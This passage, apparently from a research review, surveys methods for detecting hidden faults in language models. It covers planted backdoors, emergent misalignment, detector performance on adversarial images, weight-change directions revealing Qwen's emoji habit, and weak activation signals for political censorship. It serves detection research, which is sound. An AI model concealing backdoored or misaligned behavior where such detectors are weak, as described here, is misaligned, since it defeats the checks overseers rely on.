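Nearly all the evidence comes from faults that researchers planted. Emergent misalignment is a partial exception, because the researchers chose the harmful training data but did not directly train the broader misbehavior. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to fool a classifier, are another, because they exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. EleutherAI's activation-based detector detected them with an AUROC of about 0.8 in an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance in one trained to resist them.

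Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for unplanted behavior in the released chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They collected the texts that produced the most extreme values along each weight-change direction and had a language model describe what these texts had in common. Qwen had 26 directions related to emojis, while the others had one or two. In a later test, Qwen used emojis in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. The method therefore successfully predicted an unplanted behavior, though a harmless one. It also missed some of what the models were trained on. Political material made up 2 to 4% of the OLMo training data they sampled, but no direction reflected it.

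Political censorship in released models is closer to a real fault. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found unusual activations on topics sensitive in China, and a comparison using Llama 2 showed no such effect. The signal was much weaker than for planted backdoors. Comparing a base model with its chat version also cannot show whether the developer installed the behavior on purpose or it was a side effect of training.
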